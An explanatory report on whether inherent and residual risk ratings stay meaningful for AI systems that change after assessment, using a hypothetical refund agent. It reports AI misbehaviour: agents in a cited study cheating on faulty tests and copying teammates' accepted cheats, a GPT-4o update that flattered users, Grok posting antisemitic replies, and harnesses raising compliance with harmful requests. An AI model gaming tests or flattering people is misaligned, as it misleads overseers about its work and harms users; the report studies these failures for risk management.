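# Do inherent and residual risk ratings mean anything for adaptive AI systems?

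## What inherent and residual risk ratings are, and what makes an AI system adaptive

An inherent risk rating describes a danger before an organisation counts its safeguards, and a residual risk rating describes what remains of that danger after it counts them. The idea comes from financial auditing. Company managers and banks adopted it, and risk teams now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI systems can behave differently a month after an assessment, which raises the question of whether the two ratings still mean anything for them.

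### Risk, controls and the two ratings

Risk here combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its consequence, or impact, which is how much damage it would do. The likelihood has to refer to a period of time. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004), a framework from a committee of American accounting and finance associations, uses the example of a company in California. With no time limit, an earthquake above 6.0 on the Richter scale is close to certain, but the chance of one within two years is much lower. Two people who assumed different periods could rate that risk very differently without either being wrong.

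A control is anything that an organisation does or installs to make a harm less likely or less severe. Take an office building, which is also the example in Protecht's *Inherent Risk*, an essay from a risk-management firm. The danger is that a stranger walks in and steals equipment. A guard at the entrance makes a theft less likely, and chaining the laptops to the desks limits what a thief can carry off. Rate the danger with neither the guard nor the chains and the result is the inherent risk. Rate it again with both in place and the result is the residual risk. Guidance from the State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk* offers a picture of water running through a filter: inherent risk stands above the filter, the controls are the filter, and a smaller pool of residual risk collects below. (People disagree about how much to imagine away, since doors and walls keep strangers out too.)

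Inherent and residual risk ratings are usually words. A bank following Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Managing Compliance Risk Through Consumer Compliance Risk Assessments* would rate both risks on a five-step scale from "low" to "high", and its controls on another five-step scale from "strong" to "unsatisfactory". Other organisations use a risk matrix, a table that combines a likelihood band and a consequence band into one rating, though this method has its own faults.

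### From auditing to company management and banking

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning error or fraud large enough to matter. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the regulator of American auditors, defines audit risk as the risk of giving the wrong opinion when the statements are in fact materially misstated. For that to happen, a misstatement has to arise, the company's own controls have to miss it, and then the auditor's tests have to miss it as well. AccountingTools' *Audit risk model definition* gives the usual formula, which multiplies the three chances:

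audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In auditing, inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises, before the auditor considers any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures fail to find it. If these chances are 25%, 30% and 10%, figures taken from *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (Leslie, 1984), the audit risk is their product, 0.75%.

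Leslie recounts that the earlier American auditing standard, SAS 39, set inherent risk at one. Auditors had to assume the error was present because its true chance was hard and costly to estimate. In 1983, SAS 47 made inherent risk a separate factor in the formula. Konrath (1990), in *Audit Risk Assessment*, lists influences on it, including complex calculations, estimates in place of facts, and a declining industry. Leslie disliked the change because an auditor under commercial pressure could now "fall back" on a comfortably low inherent risk rating and do less testing, substituting a judgement about the client for evidence.

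Leslie also had a mathematical objection. The product of the three chances is the probability that an error arises *and* everybody misses it. An auditor who has finished the work and found nothing needs a different number, the probability that an error is there *given that* nothing turned up. In that position either the error arose and slipped through, or it never arose, so the number is:

(inherent × control × detection) ÷ [(inherent × control × detection) + (1 − inherent)]

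At an inherent risk of 25%, the simple product (0.75%) is close to the corrected figure (about 1%). At 75%, the simple product is 2.25% but the corrected figure is 8.3%. Multiplication therefore understates risk most when inherent risk is high, which is when understating it does the most harm.

A second complaint is that inherent and control risk may not be independent. In *Research Summary 2*, Messier and Austen (2000) gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases and had them assess both risks in each. The two assessments rose and fell together. This is evidence about how auditors think rather than how misstatements happen, but Konrath gives a reason to believe the risks themselves can move together. In Konrath's invented case, a computer maker reports earnings up by a third in a year when its industry's earnings have halved. Such pressure gives managers a motive both to misstate the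 accounts and to override the controls that would catch the misstatements. Multiplying the two risks can still give a correct result, but only if the auditor estimates control risk for the errors that such a company would make.

COSO's 2004 framework brought inherent and residual risk from auditing into general management. It defines inherent risk as the risk in the absence of any action that management might take to alter likelihood or impact, and residual risk as what remains after management's response. Managers first assess the inherent risk, then choose to avoid, reduce, share (by buying insurance, for example) or accept it, and finally assess what is left. In a comparison with its older framework on internal control, COSO adds that both ratings should preferably use the same unit as the objective at stake, such as money for a budget. Auditors separate inherent risk from control risk,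 whereas the 2004 framework in effect separates risk before management's response from risk after it. It leaves out detection risk because managers are not giving an opinion on accounts.

The move from auditing to management also meant rating future events instead of past ones, a change that matters more for AI. An auditor's figures may be wrong, but they cover a period that has ended. A manager has to rate events that have yet to happen, in a business that keeps changing during the assessment. COSO warns that the factors behind past events may change over time.

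Banks made inherent and residual risk ratings routine. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, introduced its principles on operational risk in 2003 and revised them in 2011 and 2021, according to the BIS's *Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk (PSMOR)*. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Banks usually assess it with a risk and control self-assessment, which O'Reilly's *Risk and Control Self-Assessments*, a textbook chapter, describes as a workshop-style discussion in which a business unit rates its own main risks and controls. The Committee's current text, *Operational risk* (2026), describes assessments that cover inherent risk, the effectiveness of controls and residual risk, with enough detail for an independent reviewer to see how the bank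 reached its ratings. In *How AI Can Transform Risk Self-Assessments in Banking*, Coppola, Fantini and colleagues (2026) call the self-assessment the primary tool for measuring banks' non-financial risks, but report that people often regard it as a box-checking exercise. They write for a consultancy that advises banks on the subject, though the complaint is a familiar one.

Despite this wide use, inherent risk has no agreed international definition. ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, does not define it. According to IRMSA's *Inherent Risk*, a polemic from the Institute of Risk Management South Africa, the experts on the standard's committee could not reach a consensus. ISO's separate vocabulary, which BCMpedia's *Residual Risk* reproduces, does define residual risk, as the risk remaining after treatment. It notes that residual risk can contain risk that nobody has identified,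 so a low residual rating covers only the harms that somebody thought to list.

### What organisations use the pair for

One use of these ratings is to decide which systems get close attention. An organisation with hundreds of systems cannot study each in depth, and COSO advises that a risk with low likelihood and little impact generally needs no further work, while one that is high on both needs a great deal. The inherent rating suits this sorting better than the residual one, because a dangerous system with good controls can have a low residual rating and still do serious harm if a control fails. For the same reason, Protecht recommends that boards be told about every risk with very high inherent impact, and that scenario exercises start from those risks.

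The gap between the two ratings is supposed to show how much the controls reduce risk. If the building's risk falls from "high" to "low" mostly because of the guard, the guard is what Protecht calls a key control, and auditors should test that control before the others. According to IRMSA's essay, executives point to the drop from inherent to residual risk as proof of good management and give themselves "an undeserved pat on the back". This criticism is valid when both ratings are guesses, because anyone can widen the gap by guessing a higher inherent risk. The PCAOB's standard partly addresses this problem by requiring evidence from tests of a control when an auditor relies on it to rate control risk below the maximum.

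Finally, the residual rating supports a decision to accept the risk. The Basel Committee expects a bank approving a new product or system to consider the inherent risks, the necessary controls and the residual risk, and to set limits for both inherent and residual risk. Someone with authority then compares the residual risk with the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk it has said it will accept. The same sequence also applies to AI agents, which act through other software instead of only producing text. LatticeFlow, an AI evaluation company, includes in its controls for agents an assessment of likelihood times impact before development or deployment. The assessor weighs factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions, and the organisation then formally accepts the residual risk.

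### What makes an AI system adaptive

The European Union's AI Act includes the words "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" in its definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, explain adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change during use, so the same input may later give a different result. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system that stops learning at release can still be an AI system under the Act.

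That reading is too narrow for rating risk. It includes a spam filter that keeps training on its users' reports, but excludes a chatbot that learns nothing while its owner rewrites its instructions every week. The person rating the chatbot needs to know that its behaviour has changed, and whether learning caused the change matters much less. From here on, this report calls an AI system adaptive if its behaviour can change after someone has assessed it, through new weights, new settings, new inputs or the reactions of people and other systems. These four categories are a working tool for raters and do not come from the Act or the guidelines.

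A hypothetical retailer illustrates the division. It uses an AI agent to settle 10,000 refund requests a day, and the agent may pay up to $500 on each. The agent pays wrongly in 2% of cases, and each wrong payment loses the retailer $100 on average.

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that largely determine how it responds to a given input. Suppose the retailer rents its model from a developer. When the developer retrains the model or replaces it with a successor, the agent may become more generous to, say, customers who report that a parcel never arrived, even though the retailer has changed nothing.

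Settings are the parts of the system that the retailer can change without retraining the model. They include the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with each request), the tools (other programs the agent can call, such as the payment system) and the memory (notes the agent keeps from earlier conversations). If a manager adds a line to the system prompt about keeping customers happy over Christmas, that changes a system a colleague rated in October. Memory can also change without a manager's involvement, because the agent may write to it during normal work.

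Inputs and context can change even when the weights and settings stay the same. If the retailer starts selling electronics or opens in a new country, the agent will receive requests unlike those in its original test. The 2% error rate applied to the old mix of requests. Practitioners use the term "drift" for changes over time in a system's inputs or behaviour that make earlier test results less valid.

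Reactions come from anyone who can gain by learning how the agent works. Customers swap tips about which wording gets a refund. A fraudster tries fifty stories, finds one that works and sends it in bulk, and other people's AI agents could run the same search continuously. Unlike a seasonal change in requests, fraudsters' attempts target whatever the controls miss, so the errors that reach the retailer become more frequent and harder to catch.

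### The doubt about a moving system

Both ratings are reliable only while what they describe stays about the same. If the retailer rates its agent in October and relies on the result in December, the inherent rating is valid only if the agent still makes about as many mistakes, at about the same cost. For the residual rating to be valid, the controls must also still stop the same share of those mistakes.

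The older frameworks allow for ratings to change. COSO describes risk assessment as continuous and iterative, and the Basel Committee tells banks to revise their policies when the outside environment changes. But the Committee's account of change management starts from the bank's own decisions. It says exposure generally evolves "when a bank initiates change", for instance by launching a product or modifying a technology system. That description fits a rewritten system prompt reasonably well, a developer's overnight update badly, and a new fraud story hardly at all, since the retailer made no decision and may not have noticed anything.

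American bank regulators seem to have had some of the same difficulty. The blogger quintona reports in *Agent Risk Management* that three federal agencies revised their guidance on the risks of banks' models in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI because they considered it novel and rapidly evolving. The exclusion leaves the people who must rate such systems with less official guidance than they have for a credit-scoring model, though it does not show that rating these systems is impossible.

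The auditors' dispute about independence also applies when fraudsters react. When the retailer adds a filter that blocks one fraudulent story, fraudsters switch to another that both fools the agent and passes the filter. The agent's error rate and the filter's success rate then depend on each other, so nobody can measure each one once and multiply them.

A refund desk with human clerks also faces customers who learn its habits, and its staff come and go, yet companies regularly rate the risks of such desks. But clerks change one at a time and make different mistakes from one another, whereas a new set of weights can alter the handling of all 10,000 daily requests on the same night. Doubts about the ratings are therefore most serious for changes that affect every request at once and come without notice. The retailer can repair the ratings much more easily after a change that it makes itself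 and can date.

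## Deciding what to rate: the model, the configured system or the use

To tell when its refund agent changed, the retailer needs a record of what it rated in October. "The refund agent" could mean the model, which the retailer and many other companies rent. It could mean that model together with the retailer's own prompt, tools, payment limit and data. Or it could mean the job of settling refunds, whatever software does it. An assessor can rate any of these, and the three ratings can differ widely.

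### What each choice captures and misses

A rating of the model covers the weights as the developer supplies them. The developer can test for tendencies that may appear in any product that uses the model, such as inventing facts or helping with dangerous requests, and one assessment then serves thousands of customers who could not carry it out themselves. But nobody can judge the consequences of a mistake without knowing what the model can access or change, and the developer doesn't know that one of those customers lets the model pay out $500 at a time.

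Rating the use starts with who is affected and how badly a mistake could hurt them. The EU's AI Act does much of its classification this way, with a list of sensitive areas that includes employment, education and law enforcement. Such a rating is stable because it depends on the use rather than the model. If a retailer replaces the model that handles its refunds, the rating stays the same, even if the new model makes more mistakes.

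A configured system is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, controls and setting of use. This is what pays the customers, so it is what the retailer can test for wrong payments. The drawback is that it changes more often than the model or the use. For example, if the manager adds a line about Christmas to the prompt, the result is, strictly speaking, a new configured system.

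It is easy to rate one of these and label it as another. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching human supervision to "the level of AI model risk", but they classify use cases, such as approving bank loans and scheduling patients. The method is reasonable, but the label is risky because a hospital manager who sees "model risk: low" beside the scheduling system might use the same model to sort emergency patients, believing that somebody has already cleared it.

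### One model in two settings

*The risk of an AI system*, a post on a discussion platform run by the European Commission, considers one model in three jobs: summarising internal notes, ranking job applicants and triggering payments in a company's finance software. A mistake in the first job wastes somebody's time, in the second it may shut a qualified person out of work, and in the third it moves money. The post concludes that most of the practical risk comes from where the model runs and what it can do there, though it grants that the model has some risk of its own.

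Suppose the retailer also uses its rented model to draft 10,000 replies a day, which clerks read before sending, and 2% of the drafts are wrong. The refund and drafting systems then each make 200 mistakes a day. At $100 each, the refund mistakes cost $20,000 a day. If a clerk needs a minute to fix a bad draft, the drafting mistakes take a little over three hours a day to fix.

The failure rate in that calculation depends on more than the model. Multiplying the rate from the developer's tests of the model by the severity of a failure in a particular use can therefore give the wrong risk. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to several models on their own, and then to the same models inside five agent programs built for scientists. Such a program, known as a harness, gives the model its instructions and tools and controls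 when it is called. The researchers made each request three times and counted a failure if any of the three answers was harmful.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the requests without a harness. It failed on 72% inside one harness, 20% and 24% inside two others, and 2% inside a fourth. No harness raised the failure rate of GPT-6-Luna, the newest model tested. A harness doesn't necessarily make a model less safe, so the assessor has to test the two together to find out whether it does.

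### Changes that got past the checks

New weights can change how a model behaves even when its name stays the same. In April 2025, GPT-4o was a main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it under that name since May 2024, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update that went out on 24 and 25 April made the model flatter people, feed their anger and encourage impulsive acts.

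OpenAI's automated tests had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery, and OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

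The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they made the model flatter users. Someone who assessed each change and added up the results would have missed this. OpenAI's first repair used a new setting to offset the new weights, so between Sunday night and Tuesday ChatGPT's behaviour depended on both, and a rating of the model alone could not have described it.

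An update to xAI's chatbot Grok changed its settings but not the model. Grok answers people who tag it in posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, gave the bot outdated instructions. Grok then began to publish antisemitic posts. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and xAI took the bot offline that afternoon, 16 hours after the update.

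xAI experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces on a blog. One told the bot not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. When the bot answered an extremist post, reflecting the tone meant writing something extremist, so the harm depended on the inputs as well as the settings.

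xAI says that it tests each new model alone and then tests the assembled bot, including its system prompt. The old instructions reached the public anyway, through a change to the surrounding code. The company also said that the fault was independent of the underlying model and that none of its other Grok services had the problem. A rating of the model would have been as accurate on 8 July as on 6 July, and no use to anyone reading X.

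Anthropic's difficulties in the late summer of 2025 needed neither a new model nor a new prompt. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, gives the company's account of three faults in the machinery that runs its Claude models:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts.
- From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into computer code.
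- A code change released on 25 August exposed an old flaw in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. Claude sometimes lost the most likely next word from the options it was choosing between.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, dates the first fault from 5 August to 4 September. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share. It peaked at 16% on 31 August. The last corrections reached every platform on 18 September.

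Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which hid some of the damage from the tests. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported. Detailed complaints from users helped the company isolate the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer who found the promised remedies weak because they relied on more evaluations of the model's answers when the code itself seemed to lack basic tests.

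Customers' exposure depended on where they bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Two retailers with the same model, prompt and tools could therefore have had quite different failure rates that August. This kind of fault doesn't come from weights, settings, inputs or reactions, so a rater should add a fifth source of change, the infrastructure that runs the model.

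Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that caused problems in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March that made the agent lose its earlier reasoning, and on 16 April added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm from that instruction. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, saw a 3% drop on one of them, and withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Customers who called the same models directly, without Claude Code, were not affected.

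These are the companies' own accounts of failures that users had already noticed. They show that behaviour can change after a careful assessment, but a rater can't learn from them how often that happens or how many smaller changes nobody reported.

### Other agents and other wordings

A system's behaviour can also change even if neither its owner nor its supplier has changed anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study whether they learn to cheat from one another. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

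Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to pass the test, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where each could open a record of its teammates' submissions from the previous round. An automatic check marked every submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record showed an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. All the agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

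A single sentence in the team instructions also made a large difference to how often agents cheated. In the teams' first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the excess to that sentence, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they received it, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

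Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

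The choice of model still mattered a great deal. One accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Rating the system without considering the model would miss that difference, and rating gpt-4.1 only on solo tests would miss the effect of the team.

Every task in the study was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures do not show how often cheating starts in real companies. They still give the retailer a reason for caution if it tests one refund agent alone and then runs ten that share a log of settled claims. An invented story marked "approved" in the log might become a precedent for the other nine.

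Customers word the same request in many ways. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions in six standard tests, kept only the rewordings that AI judges confirmed as equivalent, and put them to more than twenty models. The median model answered 20–24% of the questions in the mathematics and tool-use tests correctly under some wordings and wrongly under others. The share was 37% in a test of general knowledge and 55% in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

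Some of that could be chance, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers checked this with four models and three of the tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations, rewording the prompt changed the result more often than repeating it did. On TruthfulQA, the result for one small model, Qwen-3 8B, changed on 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings.

This matters to the retailer because a fraudster can try again. If a false claim gets past the agent under a share *a* of its possible wordings, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen wordings succeeds is

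1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

Faghih and colleagues use this formula, averaged over questions, for a user who needs only one good answer. It also applies to a fraudster who needs only one payment. Two agents might each pay 5% of false claims on the first attempt. The first always pays the same 5%, however the fraudster words them, and never pays the rest. The second has a 5% chance of paying any false claim each time the wording changes. If the fraudster tries five wordings of each claim, the first agent still pays 5% of false claims, but the second pays 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The average error rate on one set of wordings would be about 5% for both agents, so it would not reveal this difference.

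The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) compared four equivalent wordings of clinical prompts and found near-perfect agreement for Gemini 3 Pro (0.964) and GPT-5 (0.947). Weaker open models were much less consistent. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), Thakur, An and colleagues found that Microsoft's small open model Phi-4 scored 93.4% on a test of school mathematics, but only 38.2% when it had to answer every rewording of a problem correctly.

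That second number should be interpreted carefully, because the researchers used about twenty rewordings per problem on average. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each rewording would get all twenty right on only 36% of problems. The retailer should therefore decide how many attempts a customer realistically gets, and test its own agent with that many.

### What to write down

The practical rule is to rate a configured system with recorded versions, for a stated use and a stated range of conditions. The record need not be long. For the refund agent in October it might look like this:

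| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Settling customers' refund claims |
| Model | Developer, exact version, date of the last known update |
| Supplier | Direct from the developer or through a named cloud platform |
| Settings | System prompt version 14, standard reasoning level, memory off |
| Tools and permissions | Payments up to $500 per claim; order history, read only |
| Other agents | None, and no shared log |
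| Conditions | Home country only, no electronics, 10,000 claims a day |
| Controls | Each one that the retailer has confirmed to be running |
| Tests | Date, set of claims, wordings tried, grader and grader's prompt |

The controls need confirming because companies sometimes count safeguards that turn out to be absent. The last row is there because a change in the measurement method can look like a change in the system. Many assessors use a second AI model to grade the first one's answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of a grader's prompt, and the measured share of harmful answers from one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. If the retailer rewrote its grader's prompt between October and December, it could record a drop in risk that never happened.

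Some entries will have gaps because suppliers do not announce every change, which banks also complain about. Writing "unknown" is better than leaving a blank because it shows whoever approves the rating where it might fail. Even a full record would not have revealed Anthropic's misrouted requests, since nothing that a customer could write down had changed. The record establishes what the October rating refers to, but the retailer has to test the system again to learn whether it still behaves as it did then.

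### Whether this makes too many things to rate

The obvious objection to rating each configured system is the number of assessments required. With three model versions, ten prompts, four countries, and memory either on or off, the retailer has 240 configured systems, all doing one job. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the way the software coordinates them changes. A manager who edits the prompt every week would trigger 52 assessments a year for a single agent. A risk team with hundreds of systems could not keep up, and would probably start reusing old ratings.

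Engineers in other fields avoid this by approving a range of conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of an operational envelope from aviation, nuclear power and car-making. The envelope is the set of conditions across which a system should perform steadily. American aviation rules require manufacturers to test sensors under extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration, so the sensors don't need to be certified again each time the weather changes.

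The retailer could similarly rate a range of setups, covering two model versions, a list of approved prompts, payments up to $500, and any goods except electronics. It would test the combinations that look most likely to go wrong and give the whole range the worst result it finds. If the agent pays wrongly in 2% of cases with the ordinary prompt and 3% with the Christmas one, the range gets 3%, or $30,000 a day at $100 per mistake. The manager may then switch between the two prompts without asking anybody. Adding a tool or raising the payment limit would take the agent outside the range and require a new rating.

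When the retailer compares results within the range for a risk rating, it should compare error rates rather than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to wording by dividing a system's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 98% to 96% scores 0.98, close to the maximum, even though its errors and the resulting losses have doubled.

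The comparison with aviation has a more serious weakness. Temperature varies smoothly, so a sensor that works in extreme cold and extreme heat will probably work on a mild day. Prompts have no such order, so tests of two prompts can't be used to estimate the effect of a third. The sentence that raised cheating among Vaid's agents was short and looked like routine information, and nobody could have predicted its effect that way. The permitted range for instructions therefore has to be a list of tested versions, and each new version has to be tested before it is added. Anthropic adopted much the same practice after its trouble in 2026, and now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

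By contrast, a numerical limit that another program enforces does not depend on the model's weights or prompt. If the payment system refuses any refund above $500, then 10,000 claims in a day cannot cost more than $5 million. That ceiling is 250 times the expected daily loss of $20,000, so it is a poor guide to losses on an ordinary day. But it needs no retesting when the developer updates the model, provided the payment system still enforces the limit.

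The objection still partly applies to general-purpose tools. In an office where thousands of employees write their own prompts for an AI assistant, nobody can list the permitted versions, and a range that included them all would cover almost everything the model can do. The worst rating within that range would be "high" at nearly any company, which would not help anyone choose between systems. The organisation would do better to rate a few permitted uses separately, each with its own tools and permissions, and to test each one with a broad sample of the prompts that employees really write. Connecting the assistant to the payroll system would then require a new rating, but rephrasing a question would not.

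## Setting the inherent rating: which controls to leave out

The retailer's October record lists the controls it has confirmed are running. To set the inherent rating, someone has to decide which of those controls to assume are absent. The remaining controls form the baseline, and published methods differ on what a baseline should contain. For the refund agent, this choice can change the inherent figure from $20,000 a day to $5 million, even though the agent itself stays the same.

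### Five baselines for one refund agent

COSO's definition leaves out every action that management might take to alter the likelihood or impact. For the refund agent, the obvious one is the $500 payment cap. Suppose that without the cap, a few very large wrong payments would raise the average loss per mistake from $100 to $400. The agent still makes 200 mistakes a day, so it would lose $80,000 a day. This estimate removes only the cap and tacitly keeps every other control. Read strictly, COSO's definition would also remove the agent's access to order histories and the prompt that explains the refund policy, because managers chose to provide both. An agent with neither might pay almost anybody, and the retailer has no experience from which to estimate the loss.

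The Australian government leaves fewer controls out of the inherent rating. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) counts the "baseline or standard controls" that an organisation already has and leaves out any it adds for the new system. The residual risk is what remains once those added controls are working. If the retailer has always capped its human clerks' payments at $500, the cap looks standard, and the agent's inherent loss is $20,000 a day. If the retailer introduced the cap for the agent, it is a new control, and the inherent loss is $80,000 a day. The definition doesn't list the standard controls, so two careful assessors could reach different answers.

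Walter Ehrlich, who wrote IRMSA's polemic against inherent risk, prefers the term "gross risk", meaning the level of risk before any new treatment if the main controls fail. The cap is the agent's main control, so the agent's gross risk is also $80,000 a day. This figure would differ from COSO's if the retailer also had minor controls, such as a daily report of payments, because gross risk is measured with those still working. Later in the essay, however, Ehrlich uses the same term for the risk with all controls removed.

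Jack Jones created FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for estimating risk in money that is common in cybersecurity. According to Slabotsky's *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*, Jones proposed defining inherent risk as the current risk with existing controls, and residual risk as whatever is left after additional ones. By that definition, the refund agent's inherent risk is $20,000 a day, which COSO would call residual. If the retailer already ran a filter that stopped half of all wrong payments, Jones's inherent figure would be $10,000 a day, while the Australian one would stay at $20,000 unless the filter counted as standard.

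*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether a configured system may operate, starts with what the system has permission to do. It defines inherent risk as the harm possible "under the intended authority and exposure", before the assessor credits any deployment control. A deployment control is a mechanism outside the model's own judgement, such as a check in the payment system. On this definition, the refund agent's inherent risk is the ceiling of $5 million a day, or $500 on each of 10,000 claims. The calculation includes the cap only as the limit the retailer intends to set. The software that enforces the cap is a control, and if it failed, the agent could lose more than $5 million a day.

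| Baseline | Controls left out | Refund agent's loss per day |
|---|---|---|
| No management action (COSO) | All, in principle | $80,000 with only the cap removed |
| Standard controls in place (Digital Transformation Agency) | New or additional ones | $20,000 if the cap is standard |
| Main controls fail (IRMSA) | The cap | $80,000 |
| Present controls as they are (Jones) | None | $20,000 |
| Authority granted (Srivastava) | Deployment controls not yet credited | Up to $5 million |

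The $20,000 and $80,000 are average losses, whereas $5 million is the loss if the agent wrongly pays the maximum on every claim that day. A workgroup of the FAIR Institute, which promotes Jones's method, suggested a similar way to make "no controls" usable, which was to assume that every threat succeeds and does the worst damage that is probable. Jones later accepted that the profession would not give up the "no controls" definition, and offered a worst-case version too. In Jones's example, a ransomware attack has a 100% chance of happening within a year, and the loss is either the whole value of the business or the sum of the worst losses of each type.

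An agent that handles money may be dangerous for other reasons. Srivastava's own example is an invented refund agent with made-up test results. Srivastava rates an unauthorised refund as moderate and partly reversible. Showing one customer another customer's account data is also moderate but irreversible, and under Srivastava's rules any irreversible harm puts a system in the "high-consequence" class. A server check that limits each query to the logged-in customer lowers the residual risk but doesn't change the class, which still reflects what could happen. Srivastava has not tested whether organisations make better decisions this way, but the rule suits adaptive systems because the class depends on permissions and exposure, which an overnight change to the weights does not affect.

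Srivastava also separates harm caused by mistakes from harm caused by correct behaviour. If the retailer's policy denies refunds to anyone who cannot photograph a damaged parcel, the agent may treat some customers badly while following its instructions correctly. The dollar figures above exclude that harm because they count only wrong payments.

### How the Australian tool arrives at a rating

Australian government bodies must assess any AI use covered by the government's policy. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, they start the assessment at the design stage and finish it before deployment. They can use the agency's tool or an internal process, as long as the internal process rates both inherent and residual risk at least as high as the tool does.

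An assessing officer sets the inherent rating early, and it determines how much work follows. For each of eight risks, such as the AI making a public service less accessible, the officer chooses a likelihood and a consequence. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table* has five levels of consequence, from insignificant to severe. An example of the lowest is a brief technical problem that keeps nobody out of a service. The officer then looks up the rating for that likelihood and consequence in a risk matrix and writes an explanation. Officers have to consider system failure and deliberate misuse as well as normal operation.

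Suppose a government body uses a copy of the refund agent to return overpaid fees. Seven of the eight risks are rated low. The eighth is that people who write poor English will struggle to claim. The officer thinks this is unlikely, a colleague thinks it is possible, and both call the consequence minor. Under an earlier version of the matrix, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, a minor consequence is a low risk if it is unlikely and a medium risk if it is possible. Assessors who disagree or are unsure must take the higher rating, so this risk is medium. The overall rating is the highest of the eight, so the whole use is also rated medium.

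If all eight ratings had been low, the officer could have recommended approval without a full assessment, and a more senior official would have reviewed the recommendation. With one medium rating, the officer must complete the full assessment, change the scope or function until every risk is low, or drop the project.

These rules make a full assessment hard to avoid. Only six of the 25 combinations in the earlier matrix are low, and one doubtful colleague can be enough to move a use to a higher rating. That seems right for a screening step, because spending some weeks on an unnecessary assessment is better than risking leaving a harmful system unexamined. Taking the highest rating also stops seven low risks from diluting a serious one, as they could in a tool that adds up points, such as Canada's. However, a use with one medium risk gets the same overall rating as a use with eight.

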